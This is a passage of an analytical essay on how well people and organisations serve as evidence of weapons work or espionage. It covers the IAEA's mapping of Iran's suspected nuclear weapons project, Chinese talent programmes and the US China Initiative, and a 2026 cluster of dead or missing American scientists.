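After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators could question the country's former weapons scientists in person. The IAEA asked for years to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist it suspected of running a nuclear weapons project in Iran, but Iran refused. The inspectors and several intelligence services therefore had to work out from other evidence who the specialists were, which organisations employed them and what those organisations were buying. By February 2008 the IAEA's head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, could show member states an organisation chart of the suspected project, according to Inter Press Service's *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009).

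This map was fairly accurate about people and organisations, and Iran confirmed a good part of it in 2015. It is harder to say what the map proves, because Fakhrizadeh led successive organisations both while Iran was doing coordinated research on a bomb and after that research had stopped, as far as the IAEA could tell.

### Telexes from a university

Iran set up the Physics Research Centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, in north Tehran. Iran later told the IAEA that the centre's purpose was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defence. In the early 1990s Western intelligence agencies intercepted telexes from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran to foreign suppliers. The telexes, which carried the centre's telex number, requested vacuum equipment, ring magnets, a balancing machine and 45 cylinders of fluorine gas. All of these have ordinary uses but can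 also help a country enrich uranium.

Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh connected the two institutions because he headed the centre and was a professor at Sharif. *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (Porter, 2014) argues that analysts made a fundamental error in concluding that the military was behind the requests. In 2007 and 2008 Iran told the IAEA that university departments had asked Shahmoradi to help them buy equipment for teaching and research. It supplied experiment manuals, invoices and shipping papers, and inspectors found the balancing machine in the mechanical engineering department. In February 2008 the IAEA declared the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage".

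In *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, Albright and Brannan reached the opposite conclusion from about 1,600 telexes. They wrote it for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that Albright heads. They think the centre was buying for itself and using Sharif University to reassure suppliers. The university's purchasing department placed the first order, but the centre and Shahmoradi appeared as the responsible party when payment was due. The centre also used Sharif less after press reports in 1993 accused the university of buying for a secret centrifuge programme. They add that some enquiries from the university's own telex line carried message numbers in the centre's usual format.

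Shahmoradi's two jobs are poor evidence for either side, because a professor who also ran a military research centre would have appeared in the telexes whether he was helping his colleagues or using them as cover. The message numbers are better evidence, since a university department had no obvious reason to use the centre's numbering, although a shared secretary could explain it. Porter has the stronger case on the items that inspectors checked, but these were only a few of the purchases in the telexes, and the IAEA kept asking what other military-related institutes had bought.

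In 1998 Britain identified the centre as buying for nuclear weapons programmes as well as doing other business, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*. A long shopping list is also weak evidence of progress. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, suggests that the military programme ran into trouble and began to follow the civilian atomic organisation's centrifuge research in the early 1990s.

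Albright and Brannan also placed Ali Akbar Salehi on the map. He headed Sharif in the early 1990s and signed a letter in 1991 assuring a European supplier that its goods were for teaching and research. They conclude that he probably knew about the deception. The letter shows he knew about the purchase, but not what he believed it was for. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied that he had ever done anything illicit, according to Israel Hayom. In July 2015 Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the agreement under which the IAEA finished its investigation.

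### How far could anyone check the files?

The UN Security Council put names from the map on a public list in March 2007. The United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) includes the annex, which describes Fakhrizadeh as a senior defence ministry scientist and a former head of the Physics Research Centre. (He and Shahmoradi presumably ran it at different times.) The annex lists another scientist, Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, as working closely with him. The entries are a sentence or two long and cite no evidence, so they show what governments believed but do not help anyone check it. A sanctions list issued by the United Nations (2025) in September 2025 still described Abbasi-Davani in almost the same words, so it does not independently confirm the link.

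Most of the detail came from files that governments gave the IAEA. One government supplied more than a thousand pages, which the agency called the "alleged studies". They described work on a uranium compound known as green salt, on high explosives and detonators, and on fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. More than ten other governments added records of purchases, payments and foreign travel by people said to have taken part. The IAEA (2011) judged the information "overall, credible" in a long summary published that November.

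In May 2008, Iran gave a 117-page reply that accepted some of the names of people, places and organisations as correct but called the documents forgeries. At a meeting that month, Iran agreed that the information would amount to a weapons programme if it were true, so the dispute was about whether the files were genuine. Iran later pointed out that electronic files are easy to manipulate.

Correct names are weak evidence that the files were genuine. Inter Press Service's *Politics* (2009) reports that a senior IAEA official admitted that an outside agency could easily find out who belonged to an organisation, and that it was "not difficult to cook up such a document". Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and thinks the names would be right in every genuine file and in 90 per cent of forgeries. Correct names would then raise the chance that the file is genuine only from 50 to 53 per cent.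 If the file also describes the inside of a workshop correctly, and only half of forgers could do that, the chance rises to about 69 per cent.

The inspectors were able to make that kind of check in 2015. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported that they had visited two workshops described in the files, and that the equipment and capabilities matched. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood at the Parchin military complex in the summer of 2000. According to the files, it was a chamber for testing explosives. Inspectors found no cylinder when they entered the building in September 2015, after Iran had spent three years demolishing and rebuilding around the building. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but the inspectors' samples didn't support this.

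Other parts of the files held up less well. The green salt process was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran was already using openly. Kelley notes that the account of an explosives experiment at Marivan was among the most detailed in the 2011 report. In 2015 the IAEA corrected it, because the experiment had taken place at a location called "Marivan" and not in the region of that name. A detailed account can therefore be wrong about something as basic as the place, though the mistake doesn't show that the experiment was invented.

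The most thoroughly checked person on the map was Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. He had turned to making nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced with explosives, and was short of money. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), he offered his skills to the Iranian embassy in mid-1995, and Shahmoradi contacted him at the end of that year. The IAEA confirmed through three separate routes, including Danilenko himself, that he had worked in Iran from about 1996. Iran acknowledged this but said he had worked only on nanodiamonds.

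Danilenko was certainly in Iran, but it isn't clear why. His expertise in explosions would have been useful for making diamonds or for weapons work. It is harder to explain why the head of a centre for nuclear defence would recruit someone to make diamonds, and the cylinder at Parchin matched one in Danilenko's publications. The IAEA's suspicion that he helped with weapons work is therefore reasonable, but it is still an inference.

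The IAEA had finished both reports before Israel took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, so neither could draw on the archive. The archive also reached other governments through an enemy of Iran, so the same rule applies to it. A correct name in its papers adds very little, while a building or machine that inspectors can examine adds much more.

### From AMAD to SPND

The IAEA's 2011 report traced a series of organisations, mostly under the Ministry of Defence. Only the first of Fakhrizadeh's roles in the table comes from the UN list.

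| From | Organisation | Fakhrizadeh's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Physics Research Centre | Head for part of the period |
| Late 1990s or early 2000s | AMAD Plan | Executive officer |
| After the halt in late 2003 | SADAT, a group of research centres | Main organiser |
| Mid-2008 | Malek Ashtar University of Technology, Tehran | Head |
| February 2011 | SPND, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research | Head |

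The AMAD Plan brought the earlier work together, and most of its activity took place in 2002 and 2003. According to what governments told the IAEA, senior Iranian officials stopped it abruptly in late 2003 because they were worried about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran* also says that the American troops on Iran's borders were presumably a factor. If so, the US invasion of Iraq helped to stop Iran's weapons project.

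When the work stopped, the staff stayed to record what each project had achieved. Equipment and workplaces were then cleaned or disposed of to leave little trace of the work. Iran also cleared the site at Lavisan-Shian, saying it was returning the land to the city. An outsider watching only the scientists would have had trouble noticing that the work had ended.

Fakhrizadeh's next organisation, SADAT, presented its work as conventional military research and relied on university laboratories and students. When he took over Malek Ashtar University in 2008, he merged SADAT's centres into it. The Washington Institute, an American research group, describes him as a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards and a professor of nuclear physics. People at a university, like those at the Soviet institutes in Moscow, could do military research without disappearing from ordinary life.

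The IAEA found clues in what Iranian scientists published, whereas Georgy Flerov's clue in the 1940s was what American physicists had stopped publishing. Researchers at two Tehran universities, Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir, had published papers on how neutrons move through materials, a subject that matters for both reactors and bombs. When the agency asked about such papers in 2014, Iran said they came from one person's doctoral research, and it later showed inspectors the thesis. The IAEA noticed that some of the wording and measurements matched the secret modelling studies in governments' files.

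Iran would not let the IAEA question Fakhrizadeh himself. The 2007 sanctions list already mentioned a refusal. In August 2015 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran had been refusing for five years, according to The Washington Times (2015). Amano thought the IAEA could finish its investigation without questioning Fakhrizadeh, and it did so four months later.

The refusal was weak evidence of guilt, as it had been in Iraq. Assassins killed several of Iran's scientists between 2010 and 2012, which gave Iran another reason to keep them away from foreigners. But the refusal also kept the IAEA from questioning the one person who had been there throughout about what had changed in 2003.

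### Did the programme continue with the people?

In 2015 Iran accepted a significant proportion of what the IAEA had learned about the organisations on the map, but it denied that it had ever had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive, or that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of one.

Some analysts took the continuity of people and organisations as a sign that the work had continued. After the IAEA's 2011 report, the Washington Institute wrote that some activities had moved to other bodies and that Iran's military-related nuclear work was probably still going on. The IAEA was more cautious in the report, writing that some activities "may still be ongoing" and admitting that it knew much less about the years after 2003. Global Issues' *Iran* (2011) described the evidence as substantial for the years before 2003 and shaky for the years after.

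American intelligence agencies distinguished between Iran's weapons scientists and an active weapons programme in November 2007, when they concluded that Iran had run such a programme but halted it in 2003. British intelligence concluded from the same information that Iran had stopped in 2003 but later started again, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The IAEA's final assessment suggests that each was partly right. Before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating the development of a bomb. Some work took place afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009, but it was not part of a coordinated effort, and the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. None of the work went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of relevant activity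 after 2009.

These dates suggest that Fakhrizadeh's career is a poor measure of the programme. He was in charge during the coordinated work, during the scattered work and after the last sign of any work, and he founded SPND about two years after that sign. An analyst therefore couldn't tell from his position when the programme stopped or started again. His appointment in 2011 was good evidence that Iran wanted to keep his group together but, as in Iraq, it could not show whether the government was building a bomb or only preserving the ability to build one.

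People who see a continuing programme can answer that this distinction matters less than it seems, because specialists who stay together can restart quickly. Albright has described Iran's approach of openly respecting its obligations while developing relevant knowledge as a form of nuclear weapons programme. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a weapons programme, but it still matters in practice. A government that thinks Iran is building a bomb has to consider acting at once, whereas one that thinks Iran is preserving an option has time to negotiate.

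### A delegation to Moscow

The most detailed recent signal comes from a Financial Times investigation, summarised in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Iranski nuklearni naučnici tajno posjetili Rusiju i njihove nuklearne pogone*. In August 2024 the nuclear physicist Ali Kalvand flew from Tehran to Moscow with four other men. They travelled on diplomatic passports issued just before the trip and presented themselves as staff of DamavandTec, a consulting company founded the year before. Western officials said at least three of the five had links to SPND.

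| Traveller | Background |
| --- | --- |
| Ali Kalvand | Nuclear physicist with a doctorate from Kyiv, asked by the defence ministry to organise the trip |
| Rouhollah Azimirad | Senior SPND scientist and professor at Malek Ashtar University, expert in radiation testing |
| Soroush Mohtashami | Expert in neutron generators, who took his doctorate under Abbasi-Davani |
| Javad Ghasemi | Former director of a company under American sanctions for links to SPND |
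| Amir Yazdian | Counter-intelligence officer |

During a four-day stay, the group visited two Russian companies. One, Toriy, makes devices that can power flash X-ray systems, which weapons designers use to study simulated explosions. Kalvand also wrote to another Russian company, Ritverc, about buying tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of warheads, along with two other radioactive isotopes. Ritverc didn't reply, and the newspaper found no evidence that anyone supplied the isotopes.

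The trip is much stronger evidence than Fakhrizadeh's job titles, because the group combined narrow skills that a weapons project would need and asked for unusual materials. The false affiliation and the security officer also suggest that Iran wanted to hide the trip's purpose. The members' backgrounds give some indication of how knowledge passes on, since Azimirad taught at the university Fakhrizadeh had headed and Mohtashami had studied under a man on the 2007 sanctions list.

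Even so, Western governments had not concluded that Iran had resumed work on a weapon. The Americans said Iran was taking steps that would let it build a bomb faster if it chose to. Iran denies seeking a bomb and cites a fatwa, or religious ruling, by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about the trip.

The United States sanctioned SPND in 2025. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran was using front companies to obtain equipment with both civilian and military uses, and that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

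### The killings

Israel treated the people on the map as targets. It is widely believed to have assassinated Fakhrizadeh in 2020, according to the CNN report *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026). During a twelve-day war in June 2025, it targeted more than a dozen of Iran's leading nuclear professors and scholars, including the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The first strikes killed Khamenei and the chairman of SPND, Jabal Amelian. On 28 March an air strike killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family. He had survived a June 2025 attack that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen". The State Department had sanctioned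 him in October 2025, but the June attack suggests that Israel already knew who he was.

An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". That makes the map much less certain at its edges. Mohammad Reza Kia, a nuclear scientist who died in an attack in March 2026, was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University from 2010 to 2017. CNN found little else about him beyond a few research papers and an inactive social media page. Someone may have had secret evidence against him, but doctoral study in nuclear engineering is very weak evidence of weapons work. His death shows outsiders only what the people who chose the target believed, so it can't confirm that he did such work.

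How much knowledge the killings destroyed is also uncertain. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, argues that a government cannot dismantle knowledge as it can a warhead or a laboratory, partly because much of it is tacit. But if knowledge depends on experience, killing experienced people does destroy some of it. Iran had at least partly prepared for this, because AMAD's staff wrote down in 2003 what they had done and their successors trained students.

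Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN in the spring of 2026 that Iran still had enough uranium and technical knowledge for a simplified, gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. She thought Iran could in theory produce a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. The AMAD Plan had worked on a more difficult design that squeezes the uranium with precisely timed explosives. The killings may therefore have done more to delay a bomb small enough for a missile than a crude one.

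### Late 2026

Iran had stockpiled more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the war. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, believed the material was at Isfahan and could possibly be moved. American intelligence agencies had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon.

The war may have changed what Iran's leaders want more than what its scientists know. Sharifi reports in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) that influential officials were openly calling for a bomb by October 2026. He writes that Khamenei's death may not have invalidated his fatwa against nuclear weapons, but has weakened the political taboo against them.

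The change had begun before Khamenei died. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that in October 2025 Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani said on Iranian television that he would support developing a bomb if he could go back to the 1990s, when he was defence minister. His remark implies that he did not support one at the time, which fits Iran's denials. But according to the IAEA, Fakhrizadeh's organisations reported to the ministry Shamkhani had headed.

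Officials who argue in public for a bomb presumably don't think the government has decided to build one, unless they are speaking mainly to pressure American negotiators. Either way, their statements are more direct evidence of Iran's intentions than a list of who works at SPND.

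## Did joining a Chinese talent programme signal espionage?

China did much of its recruiting in the open, whereas Iran tried to conceal who worked on its weapons project. Until 2018, anyone could find the names of many of the scientists China had hired from abroad. It hired them through talent programmes, state schemes that pay scientists abroad to move to the sponsoring country or work for it. The best known was the Thousand Talents Program, which the Chinese Communist Party launched in 2008.

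American prosecutors later charged scientists who had not disclosed their ties to such programmes. A few members did things that would worry any government. But thousands of people joined, many for ordinary reasons, so membership alone was a poor sign of espionage.

### Who joined, and for what

Li Yuanchao, who ran the party department in charge of appointments, founded the programme. Zweig and Kang (2020), in *America Challenges China's National Talent Programs*, a paper for the Washington research institute CSIS, say he wanted to reverse China's brain drain and create an "innovative society", not to steal American technology. They put the number of participants at about 7,000. In a newspaper article the same year, they wrote that Li had hoped to bring 2,000 of China's best brains home full-time.

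The pay figures below come from Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by an American company that sells analysis of public records.

| Branch | Whom it sought | Payment to the scientist | Research money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main programme | Leading scientists, academics and entrepreneurs | 1 million yuan ($155,000) | 3 to 5 million yuan ($465,000 to $775,000) |
| Youth branch | Promising scientists under 40 | 500,000 yuan ($77,500) | 1 to 3 million yuan ($155,000 to $465,000) |

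Foreign-born scientists could apply to the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, but it mostly attracted people born in China who had earned graduate degrees abroad, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). *Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counted 3,586 names on public lists of the branch's awards between 2011 and 2018.

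In 2010 the programme added part-time posts, which let scientists hold appointments in China and abroad at the same time. Zweig thinks the security concerns came mainly from these posts, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2020). They are also the hardest to notice, because a professor can take one without leaving an American university.

### Why a young scientist might say yes

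The best evidence on who came is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023), which compared 399 people who accepted youth awards in the first four rounds, from 2011 to 2013, with 73 who turned them down. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI research centre, gives these figures for the years before the move.

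| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Research grants a year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The recruits were good scientists, but those who declined were better established. The recruits' output put them in the top 15 per cent of young researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 programmes in their fields.

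After moving, the recruits published 27 per cent more papers than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, and 2.4 times as many last-author papers. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 when the study allowed for funding and team size, so these explain much of that gain. The matching can't rule out that people who accepted were already keener to run their own group.

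Recruits in those years were therefore typically working in someone else's laboratory when China offered them their own. That was reason enough to accept, even for those with no secrets to sell. But the study covers only the youth branch, and its findings may not hold for senior scientists with part-time posts.

### After the names disappeared

In October 2018 information about the programme began to disappear from Chinese public sources. Strider thinks this was probably because of American scrutiny. The following year the science ministry absorbed the programme into the High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Plan. Qiming, a separate programme under the industry ministry, also took over some of its work.

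CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* lists 43 national programmes and mentions more than 200 below national level, while Strider counts over 470, including those of single institutions. *The Persistence of China's Talent System*, by the security company DTEX, argues that recruitment never stopped. City and district plans still hire under names that appear on no Western screening list. DTEX finds that China's priority sectors predict where it will recruit next better than the names of its programmes do.

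A scientist who kept quiet about a Chinese award after 2018 might have had something to hide or only feared an investigation. The Chinese government's secrecy made such fear a more common reason for silence, so silence was weaker evidence of espionage. Zweig and Kang urged China to end the secrecy over contracts, payments and participants so that scientific collaboration could continue.

### The Los Alamos alumni

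Strider's report covers former staff and visitors of the Los Alamos laboratory, which still designs American nuclear warheads. In 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that so many of them were working in China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". Strider found at least 162 who had returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. At least 59 had joined Thousand Talents, 42 of them through the youth branch.

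The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Its representative Greg Levesque told Federal News Network that it collects and processes public data and delivers it to customers. The report urges laboratories and companies to do more to identify such risks. The report also says it does not suggest that anyone it named did anything illegal.

The report is most useful for showing what the Chinese state wanted. The Los Alamos alumni it describes worked on hypersonic missiles, jet engines, warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, drones and quieter submarines. Its central figure, the turbulence expert Chen Shiyi, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. He later directed a Peking University laboratory that, by its own account, helped develop hypersonic equipment. As president of a university in Shenzhen, he then recruited other alumni, at least 15 of whom Strider found working there.

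The fields in which China recruited scientists are a fair guide to its priorities, as were the Soviet Union's choices of German specialists. But China had already announced many of those priorities. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, lists the plans China published in 1986, 2006 and 2015. Even the scholarships that paid for some doctoral students to go to Los Alamos favoured applicants whose research matched government plans. The hiring mainly added detail about which people and institutions were doing the work.

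The report has much less information about individuals. Outside the Shenzhen university, Strider found at least seven alumni with ties to China's main nuclear weapons centre, and at least 13 who worked for defence organisations or had taken part in research those organisations sponsored. Even if the two groups don't overlap, they make up 20 of the remaining 147, or about one in seven. Both counts are minimums, and "ties" can mean anything from a job to a shared laboratory.

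Membership of a talent programme would have done little to help pick out those 20. Of the 113 postdocs and permanent staff who returned, 90 (about 80 per cent) had joined a government talent programme. If all 20 were among the 113 and every one was a member, 70 of the other 93 would have been members too, giving a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Strider also gives no figure for Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States, so a reader can't judge whether 162 returns in 34 years is a lot.

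Strider's most specific claim that American research contributed to a Chinese weapon concerns a postdoctoral researcher who worked at Los Alamos in the early 2000s under Zhao Yusheng, a permanent staff member. The researcher returned to China in 2006 and filed a Chinese defence patent on a penetrating warhead the next year. Strider thinks he "likely leveraged or replicated" the laboratory's work on very hard materials. This is plausible, especially if he had hands-on experience making them. But Zhao had described the promise of such materials in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, and the researcher returned two years before the Thousand Talents Program began.

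A more troubling case involves a former permanent researcher whom Strider does not name. Between 2009 and 2015, as a professor at an American university, this person received about $1.8 million from the US Army and Air Force for research on advanced materials. The same person held a Thousand Talents post at a Chinese university with close military links and led a project worth 390 million yuan for China's Central Military Commission. A security officer would have good reason to worry about someone working for two rival armed forces, but several thousand other people had also joined the Thousand Talents programme.

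Strider also noticed that the Chinese version of a 2017 advertisement for a postdoctoral post at Los Alamos sought people on a Chinese state scholarship, while the English version did not mention the scholarship.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative on 1 November 2018, according to the law firm Skadden's review *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The department described it as a broad campaign against trade secret theft, hacking, economic espionage, and threats to infrastructure through foreign investment and supply chains. In a fact sheet, the department also listed the goal of finding bribery cases against Chinese companies that competed with American ones.

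Critics said the US Justice Department's China Initiative largely targeted Asian scientists in minor fraud cases that often fell apart, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). Many charges alleged that a scientist had left a Chinese university or state programme off an application for federal money. Prosecutors could bring such a case without showing that the scientist had passed on secrets.

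The best-known defendants fared very differently. The authorities arrested Charles Lieber, a nanotechnology specialist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, for lying about his Thousand Talents ties, according to The Diplomat's *China foreign talent programs*. He was convicted in December 2021, according to The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*, an article hostile to the initiative's closure. Anming Hu was acquitted in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA, according to Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collapsed in January 2022 after 371 days.

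Lieber's conviction is good evidence that he lied about the programme, but not that he spied. The other two cases didn't even establish a lie.

Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review lasting several months. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) recalled that he had been the division's senior career official for intelligence work when it was founded. WFDD (2022) reported that he said "genuine national security concerns" had motivated the prosecutors but called the Initiative "not the right approach". According to The Washington Times (2022), he said it had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied lower standards when it prosecuted people of Chinese descent, though he did not concede that the standards were lower.

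There was some evidence for the perception before the Initiative began. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review study of a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants, found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. The study had to infer race from names, and with a sample of that size, chance could have had a large effect on the result.

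### The government's case

In January 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that over 2,000 of its investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new case about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) still cited his figures three years later. *Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown* (Hsu and Nakashima, 2019) quotes officials who said that China accounted for more than 90 per cent of American indictments since 2011 for economic espionage on behalf of a state, but that not every case included proof that Beijing had directed the theft. ITIF describes Chinese state-owned companies that hired staff from American industry, who then passed on trade secrets.

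Even the Committee of 100 (2021), a Chinese American group that opposed the Initiative, accepted that there was "a legitimate concern" about Chinese espionage. But these figures measure what share of known spying is Chinese. An investigator with a list of talent programme members needs to know what share of them are spies, which could be tiny even if every spy were Chinese.

A deliberately extreme assumption shows the gap. If each of the 2,000 investigations had concerned a different Thousand Talents participant, and every suspect had been guilty, about 5,000 of the 7,000 participants would still have been innocent. The real share of guilty members must be far smaller, because many of the investigations surely had nothing to do with the programme. (Undetected spies would push the share back up, but nobody knows by how much.)

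In 2019 the US Department of Energy, which oversees Los Alamos, began barring its scientists from foreign talent programmes. Such a rule addresses divided loyalties without requiring anyone to guess who is a spy, but it can't cover programmes the department doesn't know about.

### What suspicion cost

The China Initiative seems to have driven scientists away. *重启“中国行动计划”？* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites research by Princeton, Harvard and MIT in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The research found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose 75 per cent after the Initiative began, and that 2,621 left in 2021. Samson reports that annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021.

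The Initiative was probably only part of the cause. If the 75 per cent rise is measured up to 2021, about 1,500 scientists were leaving each year when the Initiative began, already about two-thirds more than in 2010. The later rise also coincided with the pandemic. Still, some of those who left presumably went to China, in which case the American prosecutions helped China recruit scientists, which was the aim of the talent programmes.

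The consequences for individuals could be much worse. Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, took her own life in July 2024 after a long investigation.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with accompanying text directing the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after 82 groups backed a letter opposing it.

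By then the government was already prosecuting Chinese researchers on other grounds. UDN's *美重啟中國計畫？*, a Taiwanese summary of reports in Science and The Chronicle of Higher Education, describes a shift from cases about hidden ties with China to cases about customs and biological shipping rules. In June 2025 agents arrested Yunqing Jian, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, over a wheat fungus that prosecutors called a potential agricultural terrorism weapon. Plant scientists told Science that the strain was already widespread in the United States.

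That November, agents at a Chicago airport arrested Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University. They accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing his Communist Party membership, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. Other accounts describe the material as plasmid DNA, a routine research supply. Xiang spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported. Party membership is even weaker evidence of espionage than a talent award, since tens of millions of people in China belong to the party.

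Xiang's supervisor, the plant biologist Roger Innes, had written an expert statement that the fungus in Jian's case was no security threat. In early May 2026 unidentified officers closed Innes's laboratory, which also disrupted the work of 40 to 50 researchers nearby. The university said the US Department of Agriculture had asked for the closure, but the department denied ordering it. Innes called the closure retaliation. The conflicting explanations make his claim hard to dismiss but don't prove it.

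Lawyers and activists told Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, that the government had stepped up its targeting of Chinese researchers. Robert Fisher, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, said most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. If they are right, a count of prosecutions will leave out much of what is happening, including any false alarms.

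*Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (World Socialist Web Site, September 2026) covered a police report on the suicide of Danhao Wang, a University of Michigan researcher. He died while the government was prosecuting five Chinese researchers there, but the timing alone does not show why he took his own life.

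## Is a cluster of dead or missing scientists a signal?

In the spring of 2026, American officials began to ask whether a foreign power was killing American scientists, as lists spread online of ten or more people with links to nuclear or space research who had died or vanished. On 20 April the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the FBI for a briefing and wrote that the cases might represent "a grave threat to U.S. national security". It also wrote to NASA and the departments of Defense and Energy. The FBI said it was leading an effort to look for connections.

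The committee had little evidence of its own. Its letter referred to "unconfirmed public reporting", and most of its footnotes cite the Daily Mail and the New York Post. The federal inquiry made the tabloid story look more credible but was not independent support for it.

### The ten people

The letter named three people and described seven others by their employers. Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* identifies all ten. The table combines that article with Tuquero's *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (2026), Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026) and TMZ's *FBI Investigating Deaths & Disappearances of Scientists for Possible Connection* (2026). JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA centre in California.

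| Name | Work | What happened | Explanation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Hicks | Studied comets and asteroids at JPL until 2022 | Died, July 2023 | Heart disease, according to the coroner |
| Frank Maiwald | Worked on Earth science missions at JPL | Died, July 2024 | No public information |
| Anthony Chavez | Former construction foreman at Los Alamos | Vanished, May 2025 | Police see no sign of foul play, or of a plan to leave |
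| Monica Reza | Specialist in rocket materials at JPL | Vanished, June 2025 | Lost on a mountain hike |
| Melissa Casias | Administrative assistant at Los Alamos | Vanished, June 2025 | Police did not suspect foul play |
| Steven Garcia | Property custodian for a maker of nuclear weapon parts | Vanished, August 2025 | Left with a handgun; a flier said he might be a danger to himself |
| Jason Thomas | Chemical biologist at the drug company Novartis | Vanished, December 2025; found dead in March | Police did not suspect foul play; he was grieving for his parents |
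| Nuno Loureiro | Fusion physicist at MIT | Shot dead, December 2025 | A former classmate with an old grudge killed him |
| Carl Grillmair | Astrophysicist at Caltech | Shot dead, February 2026 | Police arrested a man who had trespassed on his land before |
| William Neil McCasland | Air Force general, retired for about 13 years | Vanished, February 2026 | His wife told the emergency operator he seemed to have "planned not to be found" |

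Chavez, Casias and Garcia did not do scientific work. Loureiro was the only one of the ten whose own research was in nuclear science, and nobody has shown that he or any of the others designed weapons. Tuquero, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no evidence for the popular claim that nearly all of them had worked together.

The most specific link was between Reza and McCasland. According to press reports that the committee repeated, they had a "close professional connection" through an Air Force research programme on advanced materials in the early 2000s. Axios found no evidence that they had worked together on any project. Even if they had, a roughly twenty-year-old connection between two people in American aerospace research would not be surprising. McCasland's wife thought it unlikely that anyone had taken him "to extract very dated secrets".

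### What investigators found

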